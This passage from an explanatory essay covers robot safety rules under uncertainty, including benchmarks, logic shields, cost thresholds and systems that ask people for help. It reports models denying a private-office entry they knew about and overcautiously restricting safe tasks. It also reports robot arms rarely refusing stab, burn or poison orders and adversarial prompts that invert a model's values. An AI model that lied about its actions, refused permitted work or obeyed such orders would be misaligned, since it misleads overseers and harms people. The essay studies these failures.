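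A second run of the test added a prompt telling the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still follow its rules. This "adversary" mode shows how much of the verdict comes from the text of the rules. The table gives some of the scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
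| "Good person" rule, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| The same 128 rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues' top result, 84.3%, is the average of the two modes. In normal mode, the best rules in the table raise the model's score by only about five points over its score without rules. Some of that gain may come from the wording of the question, because without rules the model has to judge whether an instruction is "undesirable", which is vaguer than whether it breaks a rule. So the model learned to connect words to scenes mostly in its earlier training.

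The rules matter much more in adversary mode. Long, specific lists hold up better because a model can apply a rule like "do not leave the fenced area" without any sense of good and bad. But the most robust list is about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, and staff at a nursing home could not realistically check it.

### The banana and the egg

A model that can read rules in English still has to determine how literally to apply them. Nunes and colleagues found that language models give weight to both a rule's wording and its purpose, but a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues suggests that the balance can be unreliable. They connected Gemini to a video call and asked it whether various actions at a table would break its rules. It gave cutting a banana a violation score of 0% and using the knife on a hand a score of 92%. The score comes from the probability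 the model gives to the answer "True" when asked whether there is a violation.

In another part of the demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule protecting fragile items. A banana is fairly fragile, so the wording arguably applies, but people who want such a rule have things like wine glasses in mind. Fuller argued that a rule should be read in light of its purpose, which the model failed to do here. The model also flagged cutting an egg, because it classed an egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because people disagree about the morality of eating animal products. They suggest that each group of users amend the rules to fit its own values.

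These anecdotes show that the same model can get the banana right once and wrong the next time, which would be hard to discover by inspecting the rules. Because they are anecdotes about one model from 2024, they don't show how often a model will misread a rule.

### A formula for each room

Another design uses a language model only to translate the rules, and checks the robot's plan with formal logic. RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), gives general safety rules and the robot's current map to a "root-of-trust" language model, which is separate from the model that plans the robot's actions. The root-of-trust model writes temporal logic formulas about the places and objects on the map, and a second component makes sure the robot's plan satisfies them.

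Suppose a care robot's general rule is to stay out of bathrooms that residents are using, and its map lists region 4 as an occupied bathroom. The language model could write

G ¬goto(region 4)

or "at all times, do not go to region 4". This is a real improvement on a fixed list of forbidden places, because the same general rule produces different formulas in a different building, and the checker can enforce each of them exactly.

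But if the map lists region 4 as a storeroom, nothing prompts the language model to write the formula. The robot walks in on a resident, and its plan satisfies every formula it has. With the earlier rule G ¬(p ∧ h ∧ ¬c), an investigator could see that the rule existed and ask whether the robot had labelled c correctly. Here the records would not contain the prohibition. An out-of-date map has the same effect if the resident went in after the robot last looked. Making the formula conditional on whether region 4 is occupied is a partial remedy, because the robot then has to check again at the door, but it only helps if the map lists region 4 as a bathroom.

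People can also deliberately give a robot false information. In an example from Sermanet and colleagues, someone tells a robot to deliver a cake to a person, but the package on its back is actually a bomb. They conclude that no constitution can catch this if the robot has no trustworthy signal from the world. Briggs's dishonest operator exploited the same weakness by lying about who owned the tower of cans.

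A separate checker may do better when the images can be trusted. Sermanet and colleagues gave one the camera images and harmful commands (such as an order to ignore a stop sign) from seven successful attacks on a self-driving system. The checker caught five of the attacks without rules or special prompting, and several versions with better prompts or rules caught them all. But the sample is very small. Even if the attacks were a random sample, catching all seven would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%, at the 95% confidence level.

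### Newer models and harder questions

A robot has to judge physical danger as well as sort instructions into good and bad. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which also tests whether models can judge how an action would change the risk, how severe an injury would be and when someone would have to intervene. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average, but the best score for judging the effect of an action was only about 74%.

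They were even worse at recognising risks in video. Accuracy was 27% lower than on text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, though the videos showed different scenes from the texts, so some of the gap may be due to harder cases. In another test, the models received a photograph and a physical limit of the robot, such as the heaviest object it could lift, and had to point to objects that met the limit. Every model broke the limit in more than a third of cases. Jindal and colleagues then trained one of Google's robotics models on just 200 extra examples, after which it broke the limits less often than any of the major models.

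*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models that November. Each task gives the model an instruction and either one image or a sequence of two to eight. The model must choose a type of response, such as going ahead, going ahead with precautions, asking a question or refusing. It must also identify the hazard and propose a workable next step. The table gives results for the 1,092 single-image tasks.

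| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right type of response | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Also identified the risk | 69.6% | 67.7% |
| Also proposed a workable next step | 56.1% | 55.8% |
| Restricted a task that was safe | 49.2% | 41.7% |
| Went ahead when it should not have | 4.6% | 6.5% |

People do much better than existing models at choosing the type of response. Three experts who had not worked on the test labelled a sample of 320 tasks, and their majority choice matched the official answer 94.0% of the time for single images and 91.7% for sequences. The best scores among the models were 72.6% and 73.0%. This comparison somewhat favours people, because a majority of three tends to be more accurate than one person.

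When the models chose the right type of response, they seldom misidentified the risk. They lost far more points on the action they proposed to address it. A model may correctly identify that a knife's blade points towards the person taking it, then propose a next step that leaves the blade pointing at them.

The last two rows show that these models' errors are mostly overcautious. Training can make this worse. Cui and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 safety examples. On the image sequences, it had gone ahead with 23.2% of the tasks that needed an intervention, and after training it went ahead with none. But the share of safe tasks it restricted rose from 47.4% to 71.9%. Of the cases it could have put right itself, the share it handed over to a human rose from 7.1% to 55.6%.

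### How much the model needs to see

A model can get some answers right without seeing the images. When Cui and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the instructions for the single-image tasks, it scored 32.3%, compared with 50.3% when it also had the images. Some of this is legitimate, since a robot doesn't need a camera to recognise a request to stab someone. But those answers aren't evidence that the model has connected words to things, so, as with reasoning shortcuts, a good score can overstate what it has learned.

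The images mattered more in the sequences, where the same model scored 22.2% with the instructions alone and 57.4% with all the inputs. Sermanet and colleagues noticed the problem in their own test and collected 59 extra scenes by hand, with instructions such as "Place finger under this", which may be harmless or terrible depending on what "this" is. Tests of grounding should probably consist mostly of items like these.

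### Agreement with the people who labelled the test

Another objection is that these scores measure agreement with people, who can be wrong. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes ASIMOV as testing respect for rules "derived from human consensus". A model could therefore get a perfect score by predicting what people would believe, like the second reporter in the stolen diamond example.

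There is a good reply for physical danger. People know that knives cut, and Jindal and colleagues based their injury scenarios on hospital records, so each one starts from a real injury. The records also help with rare cases, because American hospitals in the reporting system record about 500,000 injuries a year, including very unusual ones. Image generators can then depict dangers that nobody could safely stage.

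The reply is weaker for other moral predicates. Someone whom a robot lifts against her will but does not injure has little reason to go to an emergency department, so emergency records contain little about consent or humiliation. The overall scores on these tests do not show how well a model recognises either.

The tests also leave out many of the difficult cases. Jindal and colleagues dropped scenarios on which their five raters disagreed too much, which was reasonable because they needed a correct answer to mark against. But terms are most likely to be undefined in these cases, so the scores mainly measure performance on what Hart called the core. Cui and colleagues rejected images in which an important object was blurred or hidden. A real robot can't reject such images, and in the Cruise accident most of the woman's body was out of the lidar's view.

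Models also help write the tests used to evaluate them. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated much of ASIMOV, although GPT-4 Turbo did about as well as Gemini on the injury questions. GPT models helped build EmbodiSafety, but Claude Opus 5.5, which had no part in it, came first among the existing models.

### From answers to movements

A model can describe a danger correctly in a test and still cause it when it controls a robot. In December 2026, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always responded safely and honestly when they read about the situations, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

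Claude Fable 5.1 failed in a different way. In 62 of 100 simulations, it denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. A better camera would not have helped, because the model already had good enough information to report the entry truthfully. Care home managers who relied on the robot's account would have been misled even about a violation it had noticed. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figures are not estimates of how often this would happen in real use.

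Finishing a task is weak evidence that a robot did it safely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which tests whether robots actually complied with safety rules by checking temporal-logic rules against a simulator's record of what happened. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, between 38% and 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule. For example, a robot might put the coffee pot on the burner as instructed but hit something else on the way.

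Real robot arms have also carried out dangerous instructions. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test in which Robocurve gave five deliberately hazardous tasks to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robotics model called MolmoAct2. There were only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, and 20 of those came from one model on one task. The lack of a refusal does not necessarily mean that the arm completed the task, since it can also fail through clumsiness, but it does mean that the model's knowledge of danger did not lead it to refuse.

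Developers are now testing this step more directly. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announces ASIMOV-Agentic, a test of whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands, correctly judges whether a task is possible and requests help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new planning model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. The model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and restarted it only once the area was clear.

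That is an impressive result for a predicate that a camera can see and people agree about. The same model was much less reliable at judging how far a task had progressed. It sorted video frames into five stages of completion with 57.4% accuracy, which was better than its competitors but not good enough for a robot that has to know whether a resident is safely back in her chair.

Google released a newer version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents it as safer and more reliable. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google published another test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, the same day, and that its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of attempts to get around its safeguards. Resisting manipulation is valuable, but it is a different skill from noticing that a rule applies when nobody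 is trying to get around it.

Google does not yet trust these models with the kind of work a care robot would do. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the ability to stop for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the technical summary for the July planning model, tells users not to use Google's robotics models for safety-critical work, with healthcare as its first example.

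## What should a robot do when it is unsure whether a term applies?

Suppose a robot that strips beds in a nursing home sees a heap of blankets on a bed. Its classifier outputs "only blankets, 0.97", which leaves a 3% chance that somebody is asleep underneath. A simple design rounds 0.97 up to "true", and the robot drags the heap off the bed. Several better designs take the 3% chance into account.

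### How small a risk is small enough?

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the standard rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a person is under the blankets, H the cost of dragging a person off a bed, and c the cost of needlessly leaving a heap for a nurse. Pulling has an expected cost of pH, and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − p)c. The robot should therefore pull only if

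pH < (1 − p)c, or p < c / (c + H)

If H is 10,000 times c, the limit is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. A 3% chance is 300 times too high.

The robot might also be able to ask a nurse to look. If the loss from asking is a tenth of c and the nurse is always right, then by the same reasoning the robot should pull if p is below 0.00001, leave the heap alone if p is above 0.9, and ask in between.

All this requires calibrated probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, among the heaps to which it gives a 1% chance of hiding a person, about 1% do. To show with 95% confidence that at most one in 10,000 of the heaps it rates at about 0.01% hides a person, testers would have to search about 30,000 of them and find nobody. The result would hold only for beds like the ones they searched, so it might not carry over to a ward where many residents sleep with the covers over their heads.

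A cost threshold mainly helps with misreadings. It can also help when the sensors cannot show the deciding fact, because a calibrated classifier would then output a middling probability and the robot would hold back. It does not help with undefined terms, because there is no fact whose probability p could measure. Nor does it help if the classifier outputs 0.00001 for a bed with someone in it, because a robot following the formula would then pull.

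### A prohibition with a price

The formula also changes the kind of rule the robot follows. "Never take hold of a person without consent" applies even when the laundry is late. Under the formula, lateness raises c, and the permitted risk rises with it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) objects to robots whose reward function sets such a threshold implicitly, because a threshold chosen that way is unlikely to have a moral basis. In the ethical governor, by contrast, people set the thresholds openly.

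Someone who wants a real prohibition still has to decide what to do about uncertainty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers:

- The prohibition applies whenever there is any chance of breaking it. Almost every action carries some chance, so the robot could hardly move.
- It applies only when the violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply.
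- It applies above a fixed probability t, whatever the benefits of acting.

The third answer lets small risks add up. Suppose t is 0.0001 and the robot strips 10,000 beds, each with a 0.00009 chance of hiding someone. The rule permits the robot to strip every bed because each risk is below t, but if the errors are independent, the robot has a 59% chance of dragging at least one person off a bed. Huemer finds the same problem in criminal trials. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, but any court system that convicts on less than certainty will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

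Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that such constraints protect individual people. They argue that if the risk to each person is low enough, nobody's rights are at stake in the total, so there is no reason to add up risks to different people. This answer works well for 10,000 beds with 10,000 different occupants. It works less well if the robot strips the same woman's bed every morning for three years, because her risk then reaches about 9%. The robot's builders would have to limit each resident's total risk.

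In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that this problem arises for any theory that permits some risks, forbids others, and judges each act without comparing it to the alternatives, as long as a series of acts counts as morally equivalent to one act with the same total risk. Lee-Stronach argues that other kinds of prohibition can avoid the problem, and mentions the possibility of forbidding any act that fails to minimise certain wrongs.

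Some engineers already compare alternatives, for a more practical reason. A shield is a program that blocks a machine's unsafe actions. The shield in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) blocks an action if its risk is too high relative to the safest action available. When a resident faints, catching her and letting her fall are both risky, and a fixed limit might forbid both. A relative limit always allows the safest option, but it can also permit something very dangerous if the robot's earlier actions have left it with no safe option.

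Defenders of cost thresholds can argue that letting any robot move means accepting some risk, whether or not anybody writes it down. If the home publishes its values for H and c, a resident's family can at least dispute those values.

### Reweighting the options

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, change how likely a machine is to choose each action instead of simply allowing or blocking it. Their example is a car among obstacles:

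1. A neural network turns the camera image into probabilities, such as 0.8 for an obstacle in front, 0.2 for one on the left and 0.5 for one on the right.
2. A second network, the policy, proposes a probability for each action, such as 0.5 for accelerating.
3. A program written in ProbLog, a logic language in which statements can have probabilities, works out how safe each action is. One rule gives a 0.9 chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle, so accelerating is safe with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.
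4. The shield multiplies each action's proposed probability by its safety, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In symbols, the new probability of action *a* is

π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) / P(safe)

where π(a) is the proposed probability and P(safe) is the average safety of the original proposal. The table completes the example by assuming that turning towards an obstacle always causes a crash, and that braking or doing nothing never does.

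| Action | Proposed | Probability of being safe | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The average safety rises from 52% to 68%, but accelerating is still the most likely choice, even with an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead. Yang and colleagues rely on training to improve this. Because the whole calculation is differentiable, they can penalise unsafe proposals and gradually teach the policy to make safer ones. For a rule about consent, a designer would probably also want a hard limit.

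Yang and colleagues tested the method in three simple games, with two versions of each. The player had to avoid fires, moving fires or the grass beside a racetrack. They compared their probabilistic shield with one that rounded every sensor reading to 0 or 1, and with no shield. On a scale from 0 to 1, violations with noisy sensors averaged 0.33 for the probabilistic shield, 0.55 for the rounding shield and 0.78 with no shield. They report the improvement over the rounding shield as 24.5%, which is probably a difference in percentage points, since 0.33 is about 41% less than 0.55.

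However, the probabilistic shield was ahead by about the same amount when the sensors were perfect (0.34 against 0.58), so most of its advantage seems to come from something other than how it handles doubtful readings. A policy trained with it also learns from actions that a rounding shield would have rejected. Even the noisy sensors were over 99% accurate, so the experiments provide little evidence about a predicate as hard to detect as consent.

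Looking further ahead reduced violations, but computing time rose quickly. In one game, checking one step ahead took 0.01 seconds and checking four took 27 seconds, which is far too long for a robot that is touching someone.

The shield addresses misreadings, but only to the extent that the network's probabilities reflect them. If there is an obstacle in front of the car and the network gives it a probability of 0.01, the program rates accelerating as 99.1% safe, and the shield may make the car more likely to accelerate.

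### Plans that work either way

A robot that plans several steps ahead can look for a plan that will work whichever way the doubtful facts turn out. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) describes a system in which a vision-language model labels each statement "known true", "known false" or "unknown". Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, ask a vision-language model a question such as "Is the cabinet currently open?" and record the probabilities it gives to "true", "false" and "null" (not enough evidence). If "null" is the most likely answer, they set the probability that the cabinet is open in that picture to 0.5.

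The planner then collects the most likely states of the world until their probabilities add up to a chosen level, and searches for one plan that succeeds from all of them. In one test, the robot had to put a bowl in the sink, but the bowl was in a closed cabinet. A robot that assumed it could reach the bowl failed. With the new planner, the robot opened the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is inside.

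In simulated homes, this method completed 87% of the simple tasks, 57% of the medium ones and 67% of the hard ones. The same model with plain true-or-false answers completed 40%, 21% and 0%. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) gives an example in which a kitchen robot that accounts for its uncertainty puts the milk on a less accessible bottom shelf, which is the safer choice. It also states that planning over every possible state is generally intractable. Twenty true-or-false statements produce over a million possible states, so Azran and colleagues keep only the most likely ones.

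A care robot could use the same idea for consent. If it is unsure whether a resident has agreed to be lifted, it can hold out its arm as a rail for her to grip. Offering the arm complies with the rule whether or not she consents to being lifted, and if she takes it, the robot learns something about what she wants. The "null" answer is also useful for facts the sensors cannot show, because the model can return it when the picture doesn't settle the question.

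Azran and colleagues prove that repeated looks will eventually lead to a valid plan if the world stays the same, each fact is visible often enough, and the model always gives the true answer the higher probability when the fact is visible. If the model favours the wrong answer, more looks strengthen the error. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that a woman consents, and the model wrongly gives "she consents" a probability of 0.8 each time it sees the same misleading nod. Each look multiplies the odds by four, so after three looks the robot's belief is 64/65, or about 98%. The planner may then discard the possibility that she refuses.

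### When to ask

A robot that asks about everything is not much use, and one that asks only when its score is low will say nothing when a high score is wrong. KnowNo, the system in Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask. One of its tasks is "place the bowl in the microwave", when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method works as follows:

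1. Before using the robot, its developers collect 400 similar scenarios and mark the right action in each.
2. For each scenario, they calculate 1 minus the score that a language model gives the right action. They sort the 400 results and take the 341st smallest, because 401 × 0.85 is just under 341. Call it q.
3. In a new scenario, the language model suggests four possible actions. The program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five.
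4. The robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. If only one is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If q is 0.8, for instance, the robot keeps any option that scores at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.6 and the metal one scores 0.3, the robot keeps both and asks.

The method works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to land at any of the 401 places in the ranking. About 85% of the time it lands among the first 341, and then the right action is among the options the robot keeps. The model's scores don't have to be calibrated, but the robot asks for help more often when they are poor. In the kitchen tasks, KnowNo needed help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, though planning success was about the same.

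In another test, a robot arm using KnowNo had to sort toy food according to a person's preferences. It succeeded in 74% of trials, close to the target of 75%, but asked for help at some point in 92% of them. A version that never asked for help succeeded in 38%. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the number of questions by fine-tuning the language model to leave fewer options to choose from.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the success rate is an average over all cases. A robot could reach 85% by being right 94% of the time for 90% of residents and 4% of the time for the other 10%. An 85% target is also much too low when a mistake could cause serious harm. To aim for one failure in 10,000, the developers would need at least 9,999 scenarios. With fewer, the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time.

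The guarantee no longer holds if the new cases differ from the ones used for calibration, for example after the robot moves to another home. It also assumes that people answer the robot's questions faithfully, which a frightened or tired resident may not do. Ren and colleagues say their main limitation is that the text given to the language model must describe the objects correctly. If the vision system describes a plastic bowl and a metal bowl as two plastic bowls, the language model has no information that one of them is metal.

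KnowNo therefore helps mostly with working out what the person meant, which the camera can't show, and it assumes that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops another of its assumptions, that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. The robot in this paper samples ten possible movements and uses a world model to predict their results. A vision-language model describes each result in words, then chooses the description that best fits the instruction, or "none of the above". If several choices remain after calibration, the robot asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide its arm.

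The vision-language model was often overconfident. When it was told to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side" and every sampled movement went to the right-hand hole, it strongly favoured that hole and did not account for the possibility that the user was left-handed. Its scores were more reliable when it first listed the possible meanings. In tests that included 20 ambiguous instructions per task, asking for clarification raised the success rate on those instructions by 15%. But the guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would do. If the model describes a painful grip as "helps her up", Yuan and colleagues' robot may not ask for clarification.

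Asking also helps when a term is undefined, but only if the robot asks someone with the authority to decide. Calibration does not help with undefined terms, because nobody can label the right answer in advance. Whatever kind of gap it faces, a robot left with only one option will not ask, even if that option is wrong.

### Changing the surroundings

A nursing home can also make a term easier to apply by changing where the robot works. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people under blankets and correctly clears 95% of empty heaps. If one in five heaps on the bedroom beds covers a person, a cleared heap still has a 1.3% chance of covering someone, far above the limit of 0.01%. In a locked laundry room where only one heap in 1,000 covers a person, the chance is about 0.005%, which is below the limit. To meet the limit in the bedrooms, the detector would have to miss only about 0.04% of people.

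A lock can therefore do more than years of work on the classifier. It also protects people when the robot is confidently wrong, because nobody is in the room. That protection ends if somebody props the door open, and the robot will be as confident as before. Limits on grip force help in a similar way by making injuries less severe, which lowers H. If an injury is only 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the permitted risk rises to about 1%.

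Tags that a scanner can read mainly prevent misreadings, because checking for a tag is much simpler than guessing from appearance. If people in a residential home wear wristbands that tell a laundry robot to keep away, the robot will treat a woman who takes hers off as laundry. It is safer to tag the laundry bags and let the robot handle only tagged things, since a lost tag then means that a bag stays on the floor. This still fails if a visiting child climbs into a tagged bag. Floor markings can similarly keep a robot out of bathrooms without requiring it to work out which ones are occupied.

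A robot often cannot see who owns an object or whether a person consents, but it can check a register. A household can list the objects the robot may move and forbid it to move any others. A register is less reliable for consent because a resident can change her mind at any moment without updating it. The robot should therefore stop if the register records a "no", and treat a recorded "yes" only as permission to ask her again. If it relies on an old "yes", it will lift her without checking that she still consents, just as planners who trusted an outdated database could attack a school.

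**Decisions reserved for people.** The robot could bring the equipment and wait for a nurse to confirm that the resident consents. Of these remedies, only this one addresses all three gaps. The nurse can settle an unclear case if she has the authority, ask about facts that the camera missed, and notice a refusal that the speech recogniser mistranscribed. But she can notice the refusal only if she hears the resident herself. If the robot shows her a transcript that reads "go on", she will probably approve the lift, and the log will record her approval alongside the resident's supposed agreement.

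People also make mistakes when they have plenty of information, like the remote worker who told a Waymo taxi that a school bus had no active signals. A nurse who confirms dozens of lifts a day may stop checking. The home could occasionally test her with a recording of a refusal.

A robot cannot always wait for a person to decide. When a resident faints, for example, the staff must have decided beforehand that the robot should catch her, and the robot must still recognise that she is fainting.
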